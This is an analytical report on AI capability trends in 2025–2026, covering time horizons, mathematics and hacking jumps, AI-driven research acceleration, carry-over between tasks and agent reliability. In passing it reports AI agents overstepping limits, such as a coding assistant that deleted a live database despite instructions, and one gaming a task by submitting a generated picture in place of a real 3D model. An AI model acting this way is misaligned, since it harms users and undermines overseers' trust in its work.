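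Very long tasks may pose a different problem, because the measured horizon could jump after an ordinary gain in ability. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, while a software project of several months mostly consists of smaller jobs. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of AI managers and workers might then handle projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise from weeks to years. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

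Lewis's objection applies less to comparisons that use only the order of the scores. o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, and the first non-reasoning model to score higher was GPT-4.5, on 27 February 2025. Reasoning models were therefore five and a half months ahead, and stretching the scale would not change that figure. This lead is shorter than the ten months from AI Impacts' formula because non-reasoning models were improving faster than their long-run average at the time. The figure is still approximate because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

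The harshest criticism is of using these trends to predict real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. His estimate for the frontier in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, against roughly 12 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and 9 on Google's. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

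An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks could explain part of the difference in level, but a constant share of them would not by itself explain slower growth. However, four months is a short period, and Naam's extrapolations are not METR's measurements. His comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a guarantee of performance on office work, but it is weaker evidence that the trend on well-defined tasks is wrong.

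### Bursts in mathematics and hacking

Progress has been much less even in narrower fields than overall. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), QbitAI reported the later score, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved on a revised version of the test.

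Steady improvement could have produced this rise. Under the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, a model that started at 5% and gained ability at a constant rate would have scored 22% after three and a half months, 59% after seven, 89% after ten and a half and 98% after fourteen. Scores rise fastest in the middle of the range because many problems are of similar difficulty. The first and last scores therefore show that mathematical ability grew a great deal in fourteen months, but not whether it grew evenly.

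The run of mathematics problems solved in 2026 is harder to dismiss as evidence of a jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reported that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

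Before 2026, mathematicians solved fewer than one of these problems a year on average. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken about 35 years instead of six months. If they count as one advance, that is a jump of more than 34 years, far past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But they include many separate results, so they are better described as a sharp change of pace than as a single jump.

An open problem counts as solved only when the solution is complete, so this is a case of slow gains crossing a threshold. Suppose 100 problems require abilities spread evenly between 200 and 220 points on some scale, and AI starts at 150 and gains 10 points a year. It would solve none for five years and then 50 a year. The ECI fits this explanation, since its frontier was still close to a straight line in October 2026, well into the wave, but mathematicians experienced a sudden change. At the same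 rate, the remaining 68 problems on this list would run out in about thirteen months, so the pace cannot last long there.

Computer security had a smaller jump with a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An attacker needs to do both, so the jump in exploiting flaws may add less to the danger than the seven months suggest. However, it is immediately useful against flaws that people have found but not yet repaired.

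### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, progress should keep getting faster. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's main finding was that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase.

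The faster pace is better established than its cause. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR disclosed the removal and said that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, but outsiders can't check which one is right.

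Part of the acceleration can be checked against Epoch AI's public scores. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to 1 September, by which time Anthropic had released nothing better, the ratio falls to 1.3. Both ratios are within METR's range, but the difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on the date of one release.

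Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up. In September 2025 its best model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 it was in first place. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier itself. METR may have been able to adjust for this because it had access to internal data, but the public scores are not adjusted.

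In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

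Both companies could be right about themselves. They use different models and different indexes, and AI may help Anthropic's researchers more. Anthropic and Google may also divide the credit differently between more chips and better AI assistants. When a company gets both at the same time, faster progress doesn't show how much each contributed, and neither company has published an experiment that separates them.

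Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubled pace at one company is weak evidence for such a precise date, especially when the estimated range starts at 1.3 times. The doubling resembles the period of faster research that Christiano expected, but we cannot tell from one measurement how long that period will last.

### Data that would separate a jump from a change of pace

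The timing of measurements matters as much as their number. On the ECI's figures, a jump of 4.7 points and an increase in pace from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year would lead to the same score after about seven months, so a measurement at that point could not distinguish them. Measurements in the first few weeks would show whether the new models had started higher, and measurements after a year or more would show whether they were improving faster.

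Developers already have much of the necessary data. They could publish scores and completion dates for versions of a model saved during training and for models they never released. If those scores rose gradually, the public jump would be a product of the release schedule. Publishing the computing power used for each model would also help, because a large jump may fit the scaling law exactly if the new model used a hundred times as much as the previous one.

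To measure the newest models, evaluators first need harder tasks that people have completed while being timed. Finding the cause of faster research requires an experiment. A company could choose similar projects, give them equal computing budgets, and randomly assign teams to use either its newest model or last year's. If the teams with the newest model made twice as much progress, AI would be the likely reason. If both groups sped up equally, the company would have to look for the cause in its chips, staff or methods.

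## Whether gains on some tasks carry over to others

Most of the evidence for faster progress comes from mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, because developers have deliberately worked on these two fields and computers can check the answers. How much the acceleration matters beyond them therefore depends on carry-over, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves a model at others. Carry-over is clearly incomplete. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple.

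### The consultants' jagged frontier

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces it to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, the business professor Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The study randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks about developing and selling a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality.

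The researchers chose one further task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how to read the figures. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. People found the tasks about equally hard, so they could not easily tell where the AI would fail.

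The brand task doesn't show what AI cannot do today, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. That July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers a tool that writes and runs code on an uploaded spreadsheet, and reasoning models followed a year later. But models have continued to fail at unexpected tasks. Toner describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff, sometimes made up a payment address, and sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up their cost. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira still warned that the same agents may fail on one problem and do remarkable work on another.

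### Why mathematics and programming gain first

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good scores. A common version weights each attempt at a task by its score minus the average score of all the attempts in its group at that task. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

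This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, as often as training requires. It works badly for choosing a new research direction, an example that Newsroom America takes from MIT Technology Review. People may disagree about what counts as a successful direction, and it can take years to find out whether one has succeeded.

Human judges or other AI models can score work that has no automatic check, but they make mistakes. Judges who are right 70% of the time need about nine times as many verdicts as judges who are right 90% of the time to tell a good answer from a bad one with the same confidence. Extra verdicts do not correct a bias that all the judges share. If every judge prefers long answers, a model trained on their verdicts learns to write long answers.

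Automatic checking also makes a weak model more useful after training. A model that proves a theorem in 5% of independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of proving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a proof checker will identify the correct proof. If one in 20 of the model's business ideas is good, the user still has to work out which one. Lewis notes that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. That is especially true where a checker can discard the failures, which may partly explain why mathematics changed so suddenly in 2026.

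But automatic checking speeds up progress on a task only if developers train models for that task or one close enough to it. A computer also scores the programs in WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no speed-up.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that people overstate the problem of hard-to-check tasks because they confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. He says that most tasks allow some checking, that the usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over. He grants that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

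The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose ability on checkable tasks rises by 14 points a year and ability on other tasks starts 28 points lower. If both rise equally fast, ability on the other tasks always stays two years behind. If ability on the other tasks rises half as fast, it is four years behind after four years and six years behind after eight. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing AI with people once, but they could by repeating the same comparison a year later.

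Todd expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman AI on many tasks that are hard to check. A more efficient learning algorithm could bring this forward, perhaps to within a year, because finding one is probably a checkable task. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would then need to be good only at checkable work. The claim that this task is checkable is the weakest part of Todd's case. A computer can measure whether a new algorithm learns chess from fewer games, but somebody has to assess the algorithm's output to tell whether it learns good judgment from fewer examples, and that output is hard to check.

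### Why benchmark scores rise together

The broadest evidence for carry-over is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ho and colleagues summarized each model with a single number, then compared the scores that number implied with the model's real scores. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.71 leaves a typical error of about 13 points. That is a good fit for one number, though Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do.

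The combined number also tracked time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Models therefore seem to share some general ability that each benchmark measures imperfectly.

Carry-over would make scores in law, chemistry and programming rise together, but so would broader training. If a developer collects more material on all three subjects for each new model, all three scores will rise even if nothing learned in one subject helps in another. The benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations, which lead to different predictions for a task that no developer has prepared for.

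A correlation between two abilities also doesn't measure how fast each one is growing. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 30, 33, 36 and 39 in business advice. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the mathematics scores rose almost seven times as fast.

A model's general ability is not enough to predict even a rough score on an untested task, because the formula also depends on the task's difficulty. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With α at 2, it would score 98% on a task of difficulty 0.65 and 2% on a task of difficulty 4.65. The correlation justifies betting that a stronger model will beat a weaker one on the new task, but only testing can show whether either is good enough to use.

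Tasks without tests also differ systematically from tasks with them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that benchmarks favour well-defined, self-contained work with checkable answers, unlike much of what people do in their jobs. Naam makes the same complaint about machine-marked tests. An index that summarises a hundred such benchmarks very well could still be a poor guide to how well an AI would negotiate a contract or manage a team.

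A more direct test is to train a model on some tasks and measure it on different ones. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tasks in finding, understanding, judging and writing arguments, included this test in its experiments. Gains were still difficult to carry over between tasks, although the results looked promising for some tasks in reasoning and in judging quality. Larger models generally did better on the benchmark, but judging an argument's quality was the hardest of its five skills for them.

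Gusev and Bernal Neira found wider carry-over in theoretical research. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of this work but found no major scientific error in that part. Agents built for programming can evidently do useful work well outside it. However, much of this work, like code, can be checked by proof or computation, and the agents were told to do so where possible. In a sixth area the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

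### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on tasks where a computer cannot determine whether the result is good, including work relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

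Many of METR's researchers design tests for a living, so they should be good judges of such designs. But counting useful designs is a crude way to track progress. A design with one fatal flaw is as useless as one with ten, so models could improve for several generations before the count rises above zero. Scoring separate qualities, such as whether a test measures what it should and whether a model could cheat on it, would reveal progress earlier.

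The task with philosophical arguments is easier to examine. In September, METR (2026) used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and the November task was probably the same or similar. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind the dataset. Nobody can mark an answer about free will as right or wrong, but people who disagree about it can often agree that a particular objection is a good one.

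Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, including how central the attacked point is, how well the attack succeeds, and whether its claims are correct. They then give an overall score. Rating a short item typically takes 5 to 15 minutes.

One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A plausible but mistaken critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what she believes. A better critique attacks the second premise, which brings in the moral claim by assuming that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the bad critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. Claude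 Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

Cooper and colleagues measure a model's performance by comparing its ranking of the critiques with an expert's. For each pair the model puts in the wrong order, they count the difference between the expert's two scores as an error, so confusing the best critique with the worst adds more error than confusing two similar ones. They then divide the total by the number of pairs. For example, if the expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the model swaps the last two, one of the three pairs is wrong, with a difference of 0.4, so the error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13.

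They found that models with greater general ability did better at philosophy, as one would expect if ability carries over. But letting a model reason at length before it answered did not usually help, even though reasoning models pulled ahead in mathematics. Both findings come from models available in 2025. The first is more likely to still hold, since later training may have made long reasoning more useful on philosophical questions.

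The selection of critiques makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. AI models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and Cooper and colleagues deliberately added some that divided their best AI judges, so a model may do worse here than on the arguments people usually encounter. But the experts' own long critiques are nearly always strong, so a model could raise its score by recognising their style. One expert, Emery Cooper, rated almost every item, so a high score partly measures agreement with her.

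METR now explicitly qualifies its assessments of new models. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest scored by how fast a small language model can be trained. Two judgment tasks are too few to support a general claim about taste or wisdom. Kapoor, who welcomed the tasks and was not surprised by the results, also wants much more work of this kind. The tasks do show a real gap in late 2026. Todd disputes whether that gap is closing, which will become clearer when METR gives the same two tasks to later models.

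### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for faults, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

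Whether a task can be checked does not explain this well, because engineers can measure whether code for serving models gives the right output and how fast it runs. Perhaps these tasks are harder, or depend on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that the agents lack. The ordinary tests may also miss faults that appear only when millions of people use the software at once. Whatever the reason, the claim that AI is good at programming is too broad, even inside a company that makes the AI.

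The gap between monitoring and serving code looks smaller when compared with the pace of improvement. Between March and October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. The odds for monitoring are 3.8, about eleven times the 0.33 for serving code. If the odds for serving code also grew 2.9-fold every seven months, they would reach today's figure for monitoring in about sixteen months. That is roughly the delay Todd has in mind, but it assumes that serving code improves as fast as other tasks, which is in doubt.

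Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, which affects the success rate. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If nine in ten tasks are easy, the agents succeed 74% of the time. If researchers come to trust the agents and choose hard tasks half the time, success drops to 50% with no loss of ability. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate real progress, or overstate it if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would avoid the problem.

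Even a modest success rate seems worth paying for. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. A researcher loses little from a failed attempt that they can quickly recognise, but a customer who can't recognise failures needs a much higher success rate.

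### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The observation that tasks easy for people can be very hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving the ability to see, balance and grasp, so we do these things without effort and without knowing how. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and he thought we find it hard because we are not very good at it.

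This was a practical obstacle for the programmers of Moravec's time, who could write down the rules of draughts but not how to recognise a cup. Machine learning largely removed that obstacle for perception, because a neural network can learn to recognise cups from labelled photographs. Progress on movement has been slower. People have written billions of pages that show how they reason, but they have recorded almost nothing about how hard each finger presses when they tie a shoelace.

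Carry-over to physical work is harder to measure than carry-over between written tasks. Suppose a general-purpose language model, built mainly for text and code, controls a simulated humanoid robot, attempts each of ten tasks ten times, and succeeds in 60 of the 100 attempts. That would be remarkable carry-over, but chance alone could move the result by about ten points either way. The model might also nearly always complete six of the tasks and nearly always fail the other four, or it might complete each task about six times in ten, and this difference would matter a lot to anyone working with the robot.

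A trial in a simulator cannot test how a model handles worn motors, dirty cameras, or objects that bend and slip in ways the simulator leaves out. A simulated fall also can't damage anything or hurt anyone. Good results in a simulator therefore don't establish that the model can handle these problems and risks on a real robot.

A trial on a real production line would test a robot with wear, dirt and slipping parts, but factories are also orderly, and the same parts can arrive in the same containers every day. Success there would not show how well the robot would work with unfamiliar parts, in another factory, or in somebody's kitchen. At one part a minute, a robot that packs 95% of parts correctly would make 24 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily a person nearby can correct them.

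How strongly a robot's success suggests that abilities carry over depends on how its model was trained. A high score from a model trained specifically to pack parts shows that a robot can learn a useful job, but a lower score from a model never trained to control a body would be better evidence of carry-over.

Moravec's paradox still holds for skilled movement, but no longer for most seeing and hearing. Even driverless cars partly fit this pattern, since they have to perceive a great deal but avoid contact with everything except the road.

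The main remaining difficulty is that real robots practice slowly. Checking their work is often easier, since a camera can confirm that a part is in the right box and so give reinforcement learning a clear result to reward. But at one attempt a minute, a single robot would need almost two years of continuous work to make a million attempts, while a thousand simulated robots working at the same pace would finish in about 17 hours. Developers can therefore train robots to move much as they train models to do mathematics, wherever a simulator is accurate enough. Walking on a flat floor is far easier to simulate than folding a wet towel.

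## Whether success on tasks becomes dependable work

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, which is enough for someone who needs only one good result and can recognise it. But it will succeed all five times only 33% of the time, so someone who gives it the same job every weekday has about a one-in-three chance of a week without a mistake. News about the hardest problem an AI has solved describes its best attempt, but a company that wants to hand over a job also has to plan for the bad attempts.

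### From half the time to nearly always

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept. The simplest way to estimate the horizon at a higher rate is to assume that failure is equally likely in each minute of a task. The length of task that a model completes with probability p is then

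length = 27 hours × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

If a user can tolerate only one failure in a thousand tasks, rather than one in two, the amount of work they could give this model at once falls from more than three days to about two minutes.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter than the assumption implies. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong posts. The table also includes GPT-4 and METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, made before a correction lowered its 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

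| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Published 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are the least certain, because METR had few long tasks. If the ratio for GPT-5 also held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about five hours instead of 8.7.

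The assumption fails mainly because failures depend more on the kind of task than on bad luck in a particular minute, as GPT-5's results showed. Even some short tasks need a skill the model lacks, which lowers its success rate on short tasks. If even one task in a hundred at every length needs such a skill, the model can't reach a 99.9% success rate, however short the tasks are.

Task length is a particularly poor guide to difficulty for AI below half an hour. If a model had a 27-hour horizon and were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it would fail 0.09% of two-minute tasks and 1.3% of 30-minute tasks, about 15 times as many. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes over that range, so the real failure rates should be much closer together. The 23 minutes in the table could therefore be far too high or far too low.

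METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A model would have to complete 299 different tasks without a failure before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%, and METR's set has 228 tasks. Faulty tests would also matter far more, because a perfect model would score 99% if one test in a hundred wrongly rejected correct work.

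The estimated 99% horizon also depends heavily on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, assuming that failure is equally likely in each minute gives two minutes, while fitting an S-shaped curve through its two published horizons gives 29 seconds.

People also fail at tasks, so 100% success is not always the right standard. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people who had tried METR's tasks and failed, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. But an employer usually knows which jobs an experienced colleague can be trusted with, and needs time to learn the same about a new AI model.

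### What checking and retrying can add

Retries can make an unreliable agent dependable if something catches its mistakes. With a perfect checker and three independent attempts, an 80% success rate becomes 99.2%, and the agent needs 1.24 attempts on average. Checking along the way helps even more on long jobs. If failure is equally likely in each minute, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes a ten-hour job 77% of the time. If the job can be split into twenty half-hour parts, and a perfect checker sends each faulty part back for one more try, the success rate rises to 99.7%, while the model does little more than 1% extra work.

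Real checkers miss some errors. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its checker accepts all correct work but also one in five faulty results. Of every 100 attempts, the checker accepts 80 correct results and four faulty ones, so 4.8% of the accepted work is wrong. Repeating the 16 rejected attempts gets more work finished but doesn't lower the error rate, which would take a better checker or agent.

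Retries also don't help on tasks that a model always fails. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so even with unlimited retries and a perfect checker, it would have finished only about two-thirds of them.

Where no automatic check exists, a person can review the result, and the time saved depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, the agent gets it right 80% of the time, and the person redoes every failure from the start. If the review takes ten minutes, the person spends an average of 22 minutes per task, which saves almost two-thirds of the time. If the review takes 45 minutes, the average is 57 minutes and the agent is hardly worth using. A tax calculation with clearly listed steps may be quick to review. A legal opinion may take nearly as long to verify as to write, because the reviewer has to look for cases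 the opinion left out.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the need for review could grow as AI takes over research. Automated researchers work faster and produce more code, experiments and decisions to check. Companies might employ fewer people who can check them, and those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. But AI could also take over routine work and leave people more time for review, and agents record their work far more fully than people do. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time and how many AI errors get past review, because benchmark scores measure neither.

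### How consistently agents behave

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability directly on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Narayanan also worked on the study, so it comes from one side of the dispute over how soon AI will be widely used. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' refunds and bookings. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

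Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made some tools fail and changed details such as the format of dates. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails with

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that an agent always completes or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score only 0.04.

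Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and do not always use the same one. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded.

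Some parts of reliability improved more. Recent models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately, and the newest broke the airline's rules much less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, an agent can estimate its average accuracy correctly without indicating which answers are wrong. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, a reviewer can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. On GAIA, agents became no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse.

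The score deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, which limits its usefulness to users. Suppose an old agent always completes four of ten tasks and always fails the other six. Its consistency score is 1, the maximum, but it gets only 40% of the tasks right five times in a row. A new agent that completes each task 90% of the time scores only 0.64 but gets 59% of them right five times in a row. Most users would prefer the new one. The small rise in the reliability score therefore means that agents' remaining failures are still hard to foresee, not that agents fail almost as often as they did in 2024.

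Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and relied on AI models to judge rule violations. Newer models have also overtaken the latest ones in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But the study is good evidence that two years of fast progress did not automatically make agents dependable.

A count of failures also leaves out how bad each one is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose an agent fails 50 times in 1,000 tasks. Forty-nine of those failures cost $10 each, and one, a deleted customer database, costs $100,000. The average cost is about $100 per task. An agent that failed twice as often, but whose failures each cost $10, would average $1. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding assistant from the software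 company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete whole jobs that someone paid for. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

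| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026. Early reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

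The best rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months, partly because the models improved and partly because the Center gave the newer ones a stronger set-up. They had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the second was satisfied or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had this set-up, so comparisons among them better reflect differences between the models. But Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because it costs more to run.

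A low success rate is expensive because a company also pays for the failures. The average project was worth $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, including the cost of more than five failures. Opus 4.8 would break even, at $600 per acceptable result. Both figures are upper limits on the agents' costs, because many projects cost less than the budget, but they exclude the wages of whoever checks which results are acceptable. A company that could predict which projects would succeed could give the agent only those and pay far less.

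AI can't yet do this sorting alone. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched the rate people gave. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, while people put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a picture from it. It built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but a client who trusted it would pay for a lot of bad work.

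Success on these projects did not fall as the time they took a person rose, so the assumption that failure is equally likely in each minute clearly does not hold here. Agents failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does fairly quickly, but finished in minutes some artwork and programs that would have taken a person hours. Length would therefore be a poor basis for choosing which work to give an agent.

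The index also gives no credit for partly finished work. A designer may save most of a day by starting from an agent's flawed floor plan and correcting it in an hour, but the project still counts as a failure. The 15.8% therefore measures how often Fable 5 could replace a freelancer on a whole project, and is weak evidence of how much it could help a freelancer do the work.

### From faster coding to more software

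Programming is the best field for studying how AI's success on single tasks carries over to finished products, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster.

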